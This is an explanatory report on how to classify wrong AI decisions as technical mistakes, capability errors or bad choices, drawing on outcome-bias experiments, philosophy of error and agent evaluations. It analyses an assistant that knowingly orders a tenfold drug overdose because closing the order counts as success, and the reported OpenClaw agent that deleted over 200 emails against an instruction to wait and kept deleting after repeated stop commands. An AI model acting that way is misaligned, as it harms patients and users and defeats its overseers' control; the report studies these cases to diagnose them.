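# Technical mistakes, bad choices and capability errors in AI decisions

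## What makes an AI decision wrong, and three ways it can be wrong

Hospitals, delivery firms and public offices now leave some decisions to AI systems, such as which road a van takes, whether a claim gets paid, or what dose goes on a drug order. These decisions can be wrong in three ways. A technical mistake is a wrong decision caused by a breakdown in the system's operation, such as a garbled input or a software bug. A capability error occurs when the system never had the knowledge or skill for the job. A bad choice occurs when the system had the facts and the skill but still decided wrongly because of what it gave weight to. No standards body has fixed these three terms, and many authors use them differently.

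Most of the systems discussed here run on a language model, a program trained on a huge body of text to predict what comes next and then trained further to follow instructions. A language model on its own only produces text, so to make an AI agent, a developer connects the model to tools, such as a search engine, a command line or a hospital's ordering system, and runs it in a loop. The model proposes an action, other software carries it out, and the result returns to the model as text it uses to propose the next action. Both a model's answers and an agent's actions count as decisions. When this report says a model "knows" or "notices" something, it means that the information was in the model or its input and affected the output, and implies nothing about inner experience.

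### A wrong decision and a bad outcome

A dispatcher has one parcel to deliver and a choice of two roads. Given everything she can find out that morning, the van has a 0.9 probability of arriving on time by the ring road and a 0.6 probability through town. The routes are otherwise equal. She picks the ring road, but a lorry overturns and the parcel arrives late.

Her decision to take the ring road was right, because over a hundred such mornings it produces about 10 late parcels and the town road produces about 40. If delays on the two roads are independent, she would have done better on the town road on about 6 of those mornings (0.1 × 0.6), whereas a driver on the town road would have done better on the ring road on about 36 (0.4 × 0.9). A colleague who always drives through town will still arrive on time on about 60 mornings, and a manager who grades by arrival will approve his choice each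 of those times, even though it was the wrong one.

A decision is wrong if it falls short of a standard that applied to it, judged by what was available at the time rather than by the outcome. That includes available information the decision maker didn't look at. If a closure notice for the ring road sat unread in the dispatcher's inbox, then 0.9 was the wrong figure, and her choice was wrong even if the van got through.

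Outcomes do carry some information. Suppose the manager thought the driver was equally likely to take either road, and then learns only that the parcel came late. A parcel is four times as likely to be late by the town road as by the ring road (0.4 against 0.1), so he should now think there is an 80% chance that she drove through town. Once he sees from the log that she took the ring road, he can learn nothing more about the quality of her choice from the lateness, though he might revise the 0.9 for future mornings. Baron and Hershey (1988) make the same distinction in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*. An outcome can be fair evidence about what a decision maker knew, but it should not affect the verdict of a judge who already has all of that information.

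People still count the outcome when they judge a decision. In the first of five experiments, Baron and Hershey asked 20 students to rate 15 medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died, though each student rated both versions. The experimenters asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to matter to such ratings. Seven said no, but those seven still showed the bias.

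Later experiments largely rule out the possibility that the students suspected the physician of knowing more than the story told, or of operating badly. In one, the decisions were money gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where there is nothing more to know. A man who turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300 still scored 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he got nothing, on a scale from −30 to 30. In another, the physician who decided on surgery never performed it, and participants still rated the decision lower when the outcome was bad. They also predicted that the physician would be less competent in future.

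The last experiment is the most informative because the bias ran against a real difference in the quality of the decisions. Participants read about another student who picked a card from a "mystery deck" of unknown composition, where red won $20, and then switched to an ordinary deck for the second draw. Switching makes sense after a black card, which is evidence that the mystery deck has few red cards, and makes less sense after a red one. The students who lost had therefore decided better than the students who won. Yet among participants who read about a winner, 13 became more willing to let that student decide for them and 1 became less willing, while among those who read about a loser, 3 became more willing and 12 less.

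Twenty students is a small sample for the main result. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-operation cases with 692 online participants and found a larger effect. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure. The effect was probably larger partly because each participant saw only one version, whereas many of the original students remembered their earlier rating and repeated it. Participants who said that outcomes should not count were biased here too, by about 0.64 standard deviations, though with a wide interval (0.21 to 1.08).

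Outcome bias is closely related to hindsight bias. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know an outcome overestimate how likely it looked beforehand. A manager with hindsight bias insists that the ring road was never a 90% bet, while one with outcome bias accepts the 90% but still marks the dispatcher down. The two biases can combine in a real inquiry. *Why Do Errors Happen?*, a chapter of the US Institute of Medicine's report *To Err Is Human*, adds that hindsight can lead accident reviewers to settle on a single cause and overlook the others. All these experiments concern judgements of human decision makers, and people may judge machines somewhat differently. But people also run the inquiries into AI systems, usually after a bad outcome.

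Similarly, Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that nobody can infer misalignment from outcomes alone. Misalignment usually means that an AI system acts against what its developer or user intends, though many authors add that the system must know it is doing so. An aligned system may do harm by accident or through effects outside the model, and a misaligned one may do no harm. Intentions add to the difficulty because nobody can observe them directly and the word can refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence, or a result the user would have endorsed. An investigator who waits for the outcome before deciding which of these meanings to use can describe almost any harm as "unintended", so misalignment explains every failure and no evidence could count against that explanation.

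His remedy comes from negligence law, where courts judge an action on what was knowable in advance. He imagines an AI system that invented the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. Judged by its intentions and what was known that year, the system did nothing wrong. But if Transformers later contributed to severe harm, the system would count as misaligned in retrospect under a test based on consequences, and later events could always change that verdict.

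This seems right as an argument about outcomes alone, but it is harder to act on. Few users write down everything they intend, so an investigator nearly always has to reconstruct part of the intention afterwards, already knowing the outcome.

A wrong decision can also do no damage, so the severity of the harm is poor evidence of how serious the mistake was. The psychologist James Reason, in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, points out that circumstances largely determine how bad the result is. Someone who switches on the kettle instead of the toaster suffers mild embarrassment, while an operator who moved the wrong control at Chernobyl helped to cause a catastrophe.

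### Which standard did the decision fail?

A decision can only be wrong by some standard, and at least three could apply: the written specification, the intention of the user or developer, and moral or legal norms. Großmann cites the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who distinguishes more finely between instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values as things one might align a system with.

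Engineers have long known that a specification can differ from the intention behind it. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as a departure from a system's function, meaning what people want it to do, rather than from the document that describes that function. A service can comply with its specification and still be unacceptable to its users, in which case the fault lies in the specification. The paper concedes that people may recognise such failures only afterwards, for instance through their consequences, and that failures can therefore be "subjective and disputable". This is compatible with Großmann's warning against retrospective reasoning. A bad result can alert a hospital to a gap in its rules, but it shows that the decision was wrong only if the intention that exposes the gap existed beforehand.

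Suppose a hospital lets an AI assistant place any order for up to 60 mg of a certain drug without a pharmacist's signature. An order for 50 mg, when the doctor wanted 5 mg, follows the written rule but isn't what the doctor intended. If a ward manager tells the same assistant to backdate a record to hide a missed dose, an assistant that complies does what its user intended but helps falsify a medical record. Refusing would go against the user's intention but respect the norm, and very likely the developer's intention too, so whether the assistant acted as intended depends on whose intention is meant. An investigator who finds a decision wrong therefore has to say which standard it failed, and people disagree about norms.

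### One wrong dose, three explanations

The same hospital assistant can illustrate the three categories. A patient needs 5 mg of a drug and the assistant orders 50 mg. The decision is wrong by the doctor's intention and by any sensible norm of care, even if a pharmacist stops the order.

Suppose first that the doctor's note, which the assistant has on file, reads 5.0 mg, but the decimal point is lost in data entry and the order goes through as 50. This is a *technical mistake*, meaning a wrong decision by a system that is able to decide rightly and aims at the right thing, caused by a fault or lapse in its code, inputs, context or execution. "System" here includes the form and the database as well as the model, and how an error is classified can depend on where one draws that boundary. If the doctor herself had typed 50, the system would never have contained the correct figure. Whether the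 assistant's decision was wrong would then depend on whether the rest of the record, such as the patient's weight and diagnosis, should have raised a doubt.

In another version, every entry is accurate. The assistant can see from the record that the usual adult dose is 50 mg and that the patient has kidney disease, but the model lacks the knowledge that kidney disease calls for a lower dose of this drug. This is a *capability error*, which is a wrong decision by a system that lacks the knowledge or skill to decide rightly with any reliability, however anyone asks it. If a differently worded question reliably brought out the kidney rule, the model would have had the knowledge after all, and the error would need a different explanation. The decision is still wrong when the model lacks the knowledge, because the standard of care depends on what the facts on record called for and does not drop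 to match the ability of whoever is deciding, just as a hospital would not lower it for a junior doctor.

Finally, suppose the record is accurate and the model has the kidney rule. While preparing the order, it notices that 50 mg is far too high. It places the order anyway, because its task counts as a success once the order is closed, and querying the dose would leave the order open. This is a *bad choice*, which is a wrong decision caused by the weight a system gave to goals, rules or other people's interests, when it had the relevant facts available and could have decided rightly. This case is clear because the model noticed the error. Noticing isn't required, but the system must have had the facts available and been able to use them.

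The pharmacist sees the same 50 mg order in each case and can't tell from it, or from any harm that follows, which explanation is true. The explanations differ in what would have prevented the error. Restoring the decimal point fixes the data-entry error but not the other two. A model that does not know the kidney rule needs to get it through training or a reference table. A reference table won't help a model that already knows the rule but overrides it to close the order. In that case, someone has to change what counts as success, or how much weight the model gives success relative to the patient's welfare.

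The scheme has a close precedent, which concerns the people who build and operate computers rather than the machines. Avižienis and colleagues divide the non-malicious faults that people introduce into those due to "mistakes", which are unintended actions the person is unaware of, and "bad decisions", which are intended actions that turn out to be wrong. They add "incompetence faults" because some very harmful mistakes and bad decisions come from people who lack the competence for the job they took on. They treat competence as a separate question, so one fault can be both a bad decision and a product of incompetence. The definition of a bad choice above rules out that combination for a single cause, since it requires that the system could have decided rightly. Avižienis and colleagues also doubt that incompetence is easy to recognise, and they expect that a board of inquiry or a court will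 have to decide where the losses are serious.

### Other meanings of "error" and "mistake"

Reason remarks that no universally agreed definition of error exists, and the fields that study failure do use the words in ways that collide.

In safety engineering, Avižienis and colleagues define an "error" as the part of a system's state that may lead to a failure. Under this definition, a wrong value of 50 in a dose field is already an error before anyone sends the order.

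In psychology, "error" is the umbrella term, and a "mistake" is a faulty plan, as opposed to a slip or lapse in carrying out a good one. Reason gives medical examples close to the ones above. He says a physician who writes 5 mg instead of 0.5 mg makes a slip, while a junior doctor who does not know that kidney disease calls for a lower dose makes a mistake. The lost decimal point is therefore a technical mistake as defined above, but not a mistake in Reason's sense.

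*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses "error" for any departure from the right result. It divides error into bias, which recurs in the same direction, and variance, which changes from run to run. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) uses "mistake" only for harm that the system did not know it would cause.

The meaning of "misalignment" also varies. *AgentRx* (2026), a scheme for diagnosing the failures of AI agents, uses the category "Intent–Plan Misalignment" for an agent that misunderstands what the user wants. That would include an agent that read "5 mg" as a daily minimum and ordered 50 mg in good faith, although it did not knowingly act against anyone.

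## Technical mistakes: when something goes wrong in the working

A form drops a decimal point, and the hospital assistant orders 50 mg instead of 5 mg. This counts as a technical mistake because the assistant can get such orders right, it was trying to place the order the doctor wanted, and something went wrong this time. The last condition is the hardest to apply, because a language model can give a wrong answer even when every part of it is working.

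### Errors in a machine with no broken part

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) argued that people who claim machines cannot make mistakes confuse two kinds of error. An "error of functioning" happens when a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine behave differently from its design. Philosophers like to ignore such faults and discuss "abstract machines", mathematical fictions that can't break down, and in that sense it is true that machines never make mistakes. An "error of conclusion" can happen only once somebody attaches a meaning to the machine's output. A machine that types "0 = 1" has made an error of conclusion even if all its circuits are sound.

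Turing's more realistic example was a machine that draws conclusions by "scientific induction", or generalising from the cases it has encountered. He expected any such method to give wrong results occasionally. People make the same kind of mistake. Most English children, he remarks, decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. They go wrong because they have seen too little of the world, not because anything in them has broken down.

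A trained language model is much more like the induction machine than a faulty calculator. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts its training text well. The computer then adds and multiplies those numbers exactly as the program prescribes. When the model gets a dose wrong, the hardware and software have usually worked correctly. Nearly all its wrong answers are errors of conclusion under Turing's distinction. If "technical mistake" meant only an error of functioning, it would cover little more than hardware failures and ordinary software bugs.

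That seems too narrow, because people also make mistakes when nothing is broken. The philosopher J. L. Austin, in *A Plea for Excuses* (1956), imagines himself on parade, turning left at the order "Right turn". The sergeant will suggest that he was distracted or can't tell his right from his left, but neither is true. Austin was able to obey and meant to, and he calls the wrong turn "a simple, pure mistake".

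A language model can fail like this too. Nobody specified what each weight should do, so an investigator can't compare the network with its design, but she can compare runs. Suppose the assistant applies the kidney rule in 98 of 100 runs on the same patient record and misses it in 2. The 98 runs show that the model has the rule and normally uses it, so the 2 misses are good candidates for technical mistakes. If it applied the rule in only 2 runs, those successes would look like luck and the 98 misses like capability errors. Some variation is normal because the software usually draws each next word at random, using probabilities the model computes, and one unlucky word can cause errors in the rest of the answer. Frost (2012), in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*, similarly treats human mistakes in performance as particular events that a theory of fallible capacities can explain.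 Linguists make a related distinction between competence and performance.

There is no sharp threshold between 98 and 2, and the answer also depends on the size of the task. Suppose an agent handles each email correctly with probability 0.99, and its errors are independent. It will get through an inbox of 200 emails without an error only about 13% of the time (0.99 to the power of 200). The agent is competent at handling a single email and makes occasional technical mistakes, but it fails on the whole inbox about seven times in eight, so it is hard to say that it can do that job reliably. An investigator who calls something a technical mistake therefore has to say which task the system was able to do.

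### Fault, error and failure

Software around the model can break like any other software, and engineers have precise terms for this. Avižienis and colleagues describe a chain in which a fault causes an error, meaning a wrong internal state, and the error may then cause a failure. They define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, so somebody has to judge where the chain began.

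In the hospital, the fault is a line of code in the order form that removes the decimal point from "5.0". It is dormant while doctors type doses without a decimal point. The first doctor who types "5.0" activates it and the dose field then holds 50, which is an error. When the form passes that value to the assistant, the form has failed. That failure is an external fault for the assistant, because a component's failure is a fault for any component that depends on it. The assistant then orders 50 mg and fails too. If a pharmacist stops the order, the hospital as a whole has not failed. Avižienis and colleagues would count the pharmacist as protective redundancy, which is something added to keep an error from becoming a failure. An error can also disappear by luck, such as when the doctor retypes the dose before anyone uses it.

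Faults differ in how easily people can reproduce them. The decimal fault is "solid", since anyone who types "5.0" will see it again. An "elusive" fault appears only under a complicated combination of internal conditions and outside requests, or when the system's load passes a certain level. Avižienis and colleagues think that most faults left in large software systems are elusive. This makes runs harder to compare. If 2 runs in 100 go wrong, the cause might be the random choice of words or a software defect that only those 2 runs triggered. The count alone can't show which, though both would normally be technical mistakes.

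The chain is more useful for locating a problem than for classifying it. The definition of a fault is broad enough to include a training reward given to the assistant for closing orders, and the resulting decision could easily be a bad choice. An investigator also needs to know the system's goal to tell the categories apart.

### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

Psychologists who study human error start with what the person intended. Donald Norman, who analysed everyday errors in the early 1980s, called an action a slip if it was not what the person intended, and a mistake if the intention itself was wrong. In one kind of slip, a familiar routine takes over, as when somebody sets out for the shops on a Saturday and drives to the office. In another, the person forgets what they intended, as when somebody walks into a room and can't remember why.

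James Reason refined this division. He used "slip" for actions carried out wrongly, which other people can often see, and "lapse" for failures of memory, which are often hidden from them. He added violations, which are deliberate departures from a rule or a safe practice. A violation need not be malicious. A nurse who skips the second check on a drug because the ward is busy may well have the patients' interests in mind.

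Slips and lapses are the human counterparts of technical mistakes. Felix (2015), in *Slips, Thoughts and Actions*, defines a slip as an error in performance in which the agent violates her own governing intention, which roughly means that the aim was right and the working went wrong. Violations are nearest to bad choices. Mistakes in Reason's sense, where the plan itself is faulty, can fall into more than one category. If the plan is faulty because the planner lacks knowledge, the mistake is a capability error. If a laboratory swapped two patients' results and a competent system planned from them, the mistake is technical.

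AI systems make errors that resemble human slips. An assistant might write 50 mg when the note in front of it reads 5 mg, because nearly every order for that drug in its training data reads 50 mg. A driver headed elsewhere might similarly end up at the office out of habit. An agent might also leave out the last step of a long job. This similarity in behaviour doesn't show that the mechanism is the same as in people. It can also be hard to decide what counts as the system's intention. An investigator can use the instruction it received or the plan it wrote down, but a written plan may leave out some of what drives the system.

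### Two donkeys

Austin's best-known example illustrates the difference between a false belief about the situation and an action that goes astray. Two men keep their donkeys in the same field. In the first case, one man takes a dislike to his donkey and shoots what he thinks is it, then finds that the dead animal is his neighbour's. In the second, he aims at his own donkey, but the animals move as he fires and he hits his neighbour's. Austin asks whether the man should say he shot it "by mistake" or "by accident", and leaves the answer to the reader. Most readers will say "by mistake" in the first case and "by accident" in the second.

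An email agent can delete the wrong message in two ways. It may confuse two messages that have the same subject line. Or it may choose the right message, third in the list, and send a command to delete the third message just as new mail arrives and moves the chosen message to fourth.

When the list shifts, the agent chose the right message and the fault lies in the execution. Its decision was wrong only if it could have expected the shift. If messages have permanent IDs and the agent used list positions instead, it took an avoidable risk. The man did too if the donkeys were already restless.

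The false belief needs more investigation because it can have several causes. If a bug attached the wrong sender's name to a message, the input was faulty and the deletion is a technical mistake. If the name was correct and the agent usually checks it but didn't this time, the deletion looks like a lapse, which is also a technical mistake. If the agent can't tell the two senders apart no matter how anyone prompts it, it made a capability error. If it could have checked the name but skipped the check to finish sooner, it made a bad choice.

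Execution and belief can also go wrong together. Austin quotes an 1874 English case in which an asylum attendant named Finney scalded a patient to death. Finney had let out the patient's bath, asked him to get out, and meant to run a clean one. A new attendant distracted him with a question, and when he reached down to turn on the water, he turned the wrong tap, the hot one. By his own account, he also thought the patient had left the bath. The jury acquitted him. Austin points out that Finney turned on the hot tap by mistake but did not scald the patient by mistake; the scalding was a result of the mistake.

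Rudrum (2013), in *Shooting a donkey*, doubts that Austin's distinctions always hold up, and tests this one on an Ian McEwan novel in which a fatal accident leads to a mistake. For AI systems, the distinction is useful mainly because the two kinds of error need different fixes. Permanent ID numbers will stop an agent from acting on the wrong message when the list moves, but they won't help if the agent had already chosen the wrong message.

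### The list and the basket

In the cases so far, the instruction was correct and the system departed from it. An example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* helps when the instruction itself may be at fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* quotes it in full. A man goes round town with a shopping list, while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when "butter" is on his list, the mistake is in what he did, and changing the word on the list to correct it would be absurd. But if the detective writes "butter" when the man has bought margarine, the mistake is in the notes.

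The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* uses the modern phrase "direction of fit" for this difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to a common reading of the difference as a claim about beliefs and desires, because Anscombe was describing two ways of knowing what happens. On either reading, the role of the piece of paper determines what needs correcting. An AI agent's instructions and plan have the role of the shopper's list, while the log it writes afterwards has the role of the detective's notes. If an agent deletes 200 emails and logs 20, the log is wrong whether or not anyone wanted the 200 deleted.

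Engineers who test chips and self-driving cars make a related distinction between two kinds of bug. In an implementation bug, the system departs from a requirement clearly stated in its specification. In a specification bug, the specification fails to capture what people wanted, often because nobody thought of the situation. For example, nobody had written into one delivery robot's specification that a robot can be unsafe while doing nothing, and it once stood still at the edge of a crossing and kept a wheelchair user from getting off the road.

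An implementation bug is like a shopping basket that doesn't match the list, while a specification bug is like a basket that matches a list that is wrong. Anscombe leaves the second case aside because she considers only mistakes that consist entirely in the mismatch. Finding a mistake in the list requires comparing it with something else, such as what the household needed. Writing the list is also an action that can go wrong. Avižienis and colleagues include omissions, misinterpretations, unwarranted assumptions, inconsistencies and typing errors among specification faults, and a typing error is a slip by the person who wrote the specification.

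Neither kind of bug matches the category of technical mistakes exactly. Engineers also call it an implementation bug when a medical system fails to diagnose a rare disease because its training never covered it, but that is a capability error as defined above. A specification bug is a fault in what people asked for, and it does not determine how to classify the system's decision. If the delivery robot had no means of recognising that someone needed to get past, staying put was a capability error. If it recognised her and could have moved, but its goals gave her no weight, it made a bad choice, although most of the blame would belong to the engineers who set those goals. If it normally gave way to people but a smear on the camera hid her, it made a technical mistake.

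### The deleted inbox

The definition is harder to apply to a well-publicised case from February 2026. Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had connected her email to an AI agent called OpenClaw. It deleted more than 200 messages from her main inbox, according to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions, wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026).

Yue described the incident in posts on X, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted on his weblog with a description of her screenshots. She had told the agent to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small test inbox, for weeks according to TechBriefly. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. When a long job fills the context, the software replaces the older text with a summary, a process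 called compaction. Yue's real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and she wrote that the agent "lost my original instruction" during it.

The screenshots show the agent running one deletion command after another. A comment in one of them describes a "nuclear option" of trashing everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of messages to keep. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing, and over the next three minutes she told it three times to stop. It kept going, and she had to run to her Mac mini to shut it down.

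If Yue's diagnosis is right, the loss of the instruction fits the engineers' chain of fault, error and failure well. The fault was a compaction step that could drop a standing instruction. It stayed dormant while the inbox was small and was activated by the load of the real inbox. The error was a context without the instruction to wait, and the failure was the deletions. Anscombe's example explains why the agent might have kept going steadily. Compaction produces a summary, which is a record of the conversation so far, but the agent then works from it as if it were an order. Without the instruction to wait, the summary was wrong as a record, but the agent may still have followed it faithfully, like a shopper with a badly copied list.

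The evidence for this diagnosis is thin. According to the website CoClaw, the public material does not independently confirm that compaction caused the loss. Another user on X suspected that other standing instructions had told the agent to be proactive. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue's reply that she had deleted all such instructions she could find, but might have missed one. If she did miss one, the agent's specification would have been inconsistent, and the agent might have acted on the leftover instruction while the instruction to wait was still in its context.

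The lost instruction also can't explain why the agent kept deleting after she told it to stop, since she sent those messages while the deletions were under way. If OpenClaw held new messages until the current job ended, the model didn't receive hers in time, which was another technical fault. If the model did receive them and carried on, the later deletions look much more like a bad choice. The screenshots don't show which happened.

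Particle.news' *Meta AI Safety Director Says OpenClaw Agent Deleted Hundreds of Emails* reports that the agent later acknowledged violating Yue's instructions and apologised. This is weak evidence that the instruction was in the agent's context during the deletions, because Yue had objected repeatedly by then and a language model can write an apology from the complaint alone.

If compaction did remove the instruction, though, the failure could be called either a lapse or a limit of the system. It looks like a lapse because the agent had followed the instruction before and lost it partway through a job. We wouldn't call a nurse incompetent for forgetting one message on a long shift. It looks like a limit because every model has a maximum context, and any long enough job will exceed it. If the instruction disappears whenever an inbox is larger than a certain size, then the good weeks on the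 test inbox are only evidence that the agent can do an easier task.

The emptied inbox looks more like a lapse than a capability error, which by definition persists however anyone asks. Here, the request could be changed by storing the instruction outside the summary and inserting it again after every compaction. If the same model then waits for approval on a large inbox, it had the ability all along, and the surrounding software was at fault. A more capable model would not obviously have been better at following an instruction that was no longer there, though it might have asked before emptying someone's inbox.

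The answer could be different if the instruction had still been in the context, buried under thousands of emails, and the model had failed to act on it. If a reminder near the end of the text restored the right behaviour, the failure would still be a lapse. If the model followed the instruction less and less as the text grew, and no wording or placement helped, the failure would be a capability error for inboxes of that size. Yue's account indicates that the instruction was missing from the context, but it describes only one failure, so it can't show how often compaction drops an instruction.

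## Capability errors: when the system could not have done better

Yue's agent had waited for approval for weeks on a small inbox, so it had at least some ability to follow her instruction. But the hospital assistant that lacks the kidney rule makes a capability error, because it will order 50 mg again however the request is worded. It is hard to say what a system "could not" do, since a language model's success varies with the prompt, the tools connected to it and the number of attempts it gets.

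### What "could not" means

A woman sitting silently on a train can speak French if she would answer a tourist who asked her something in French. Likewise, a model can apply the kidney rule if it would do so in suitably different circumstances, though people disagree about which circumstances to count. This is what people normally mean by "could", and it is looser than the strict sense, in which no program could ever have acted differently. With the same weights, input and random draws, a model should produce the same output every time, so in the strict sense every wrong decision would be a capability error and the category would be useless.

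A test of whether a system could have done better should include changing the wording of the prompt. Hägele and colleagues tested models on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and normally opened each prompt with a few sample questions and answers that showed no working. Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models tended to imitate the samples, so they often skipped the reasoning and did worse. The researchers left the samples out for those models. The samples didn't change the models' knowledge of science, so an examiner who kept them in would have underestimated what the models could do.

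Tools can change what counts as a capability error. If the hospital connects a table of kidney doses, the assistant may get every order right, but the ability belongs to the model and the table together. Without the table, a wrong order is still a capability error of the system the hospital chose to install. If the assistant can use the table but fails to look up the dose, the error needs a different explanation.

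Further training is the hardest case. Researchers call trying to bring out a model's best performance *elicitation*, and it can include training as well as better prompts. But training can also teach a model something new, and almost any model could do better if "could" covered everything it might learn. The training data can help show whether the model learned something new. If ten sample orders that never mention kidney disease are enough to make the assistant adjust doses for kidney patients, the model very likely had the rule already. If it needs a thousand kidney cases, it probably learned the rule from them. Many real cases will fall between these two.

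### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence from performance in 1965, and Milliere and Rathkopf (2026) apply the distinction to language models in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*. Competence is the internal knowledge behind a capacity, and performance is the observable behaviour when a system uses that capacity.

Corder (1967), in *The significance of learner's errors*, used the distinction to sort the wrong forms that language learners produce. He called those that reveal a gap in the learner's competence "errors", and slips in performance "mistakes". A learner who writes "goed" every time has not yet learned that the past tense of "go" is "went". A learner who writes "went" nine times and then "goed" at the end of a tiring exam has made a mistake. Corder's errors correspond to capability errors and his mistakes to technical mistakes.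 His use of "mistake" is therefore nearly the opposite of Reason's, for whom a mistake is a faulty plan.

Firestone (2020) brought the distinction to machine learning in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. Programs that come close to human accuracy still fail in ways that no person would, and Firestone asks how to tell whether such a failure reflects a deep difference in capacity or is only superficial. Scoring rules can make the two kinds of failure hard to tell apart. When Gemma 3 or Llama 3 gave an answer that the scoring program couldn't read, Hägele and colleagues recorded equal probabilities for all the options, as if the model could not tell which was correct.

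A model's defenders could abuse the distinction between competence and performance by dismissing any failure as a performance error. The claim that a model has a competence it failed to use is credible only if the model shows that competence on some other occasion, and how often it does so matters.

### Right in one attempt out of fifty

Suppose the best success rate anyone can get from a model on some task is 2%. If the attempts are independent, the probability that the first 100 all fail is 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13%, so the model has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. With only 35 attempts, the chance is already slightly above 50%.

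A model that is right in 2% of runs is only useful if somebody can recognise the right answer. A programmer can run 100 candidate programs through a set of tests and keep the one that passes. A hospital has no such check for doses, so it could not pick out the 2 or so right orders from about 98 wrong ones. Taking a majority vote would make things worse, because the majority among 11 answers would almost never be right. Voting does help when a model is usually right. If it is right in 70% of runs, the majority among 11 answers will be right about 92% of the time.

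How often a guess would succeed also matters. A random guess at a six-digit code is right one time in a million, so a model that gets it right 2% of the time must have a lot of information about it. On a question with four options, a guesser is right 25% of the time and has a 94% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so one success is very weak evidence that the model can answer the question. A success rate of 2% on such a question is far below chance, so something must be steering the model away from the right option, such as a common misconception in its training text.

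An average score also doesn't show whether more attempts would help. A model that scores 2% on a set of 50 questions may have a 2% chance of solving each one, in which case it would solve about 43 of them if given 100 attempts at each. Or it may always solve the same question and always fail the other 49, in which case extra attempts would not raise its score.

How often a system must succeed before we say it "could" do a task depends on why we are asking. A hospital needs reliability, so if a model gives the right dose only 2% of the time, the hospital should class its wrong doses as capability errors. A bank asking whether a model could help thieves break into its computers should take a 2% success rate seriously, because thieves can try 100 times and will know when they have succeeded.

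### Do capability errors repeat?

Corder expected gaps in competence to produce systematic errors and slips to be unsystematic. If that holds for AI systems, an investigator could tell capability errors from technical mistakes by running the model again. Hägele and colleagues come close to testing this. They ran each model at least 30 times on each question and divided its error into bias, the error of its average behaviour, and variance, how much single runs differ from that average. They call the share of total error due to variance "error-incoherence".

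If a question is scored 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a model that is right in a proportion p of runs has an average score of p. This is 1 − p below the target, so the squared bias is (1 − p)². The variance is p(1 − p), and the two add up to 1 − p, the error rate. A model that is right in 70% of runs has a squared bias of 0.09 and a variance of 0.21, so most of its error is variance. At 2%, the squared bias is 0.96 and the variance is 0.02, so nearly all the error is bias.

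This result follows from the formula, so it gives Corder less support than it seems to. For a single question scored this way, variance's share of the error is p(1 − p) divided by 1 − p, which is just p, the success rate.

Splitting error into bias and variance becomes informative when a task has more than one part to get right. Hägele and colleagues use the same squared-error formula for SWE-bench, where an agent repairs real software and unit tests check the result. Imagine two agents that each pass half the tests on average. One always passes the same half, so its error is all bias and it probably can't pass the rest. The other passes each test in half of its runs, so half of its error is variance, and it can pass every test at least some of the time.

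For multiple-choice questions, the paper's main measure uses the probability that a model gives each option. The researchers asked the leading models to state these probabilities. A run's error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the right option, so the error is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as it approaches zero. To find a model's average answer, the researchers averaged the logarithms of its probabilities across runs, then converted the results back into probabilities that add up to 1. Bias is the error of this average answer, and variance is the runs' average distance from it, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions. For example, if there are two options and two runs give the right one probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the average answer gives it 0.75. The bias is then 0.29 and the variance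 is 0.11, so variance makes up 28% of the error.

The researchers also tried two other versions and report similar patterns. One is the Brier score, which uses squared differences between probabilities. The other uses only the option that the model picks most often, and counts the bias as 1 if that option is wrong and 0 if it is right, so the model that is right in 70% of runs has no bias. The researchers do not compute error-incoherence from this second version because its parts do not add up properly across questions.

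These measures can count ignorance as variance as well as bias. Suppose a model doesn't know which of four options is right and picks one at random in each run. On the Brier score, half of its error is variance. If an equally ignorant model always picks option B, and B is wrong, all of its error is bias. So a model with a capability error keeps failing, but its wrong answer may be different each time.

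Technical mistakes can also repeat, as the decimal fault in the order form does, so repetition is only a clue. It is a stronger clue when the investigator has already checked the input and the software, and when there are so many possible wrong answers that a guesser would rarely give the same one twice.

### Difficult questions and long reasoning

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all reasoning models from 2025, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Besides GPQA and SWE-bench, the tasks included the general knowledge test MMLU and questions about how a model would behave in situations that matter for safety, such as being disconnected.

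Hägele and colleagues grouped the questions by how long the models reasoned about them and found that longer reasoning went with higher error-incoherence on every task. They call the predominance of variance on long tasks their most robust finding. Accuracy fell as reasoning grew longer, so the questions that took longest were also the hardest. If the models simply had the wrong facts about hard questions, we would expect more bias there. The higher variance suggests instead that the models were either guessing or at the edge of their ability and sometimes got the answer, but the measure alone can't distinguish between the two.

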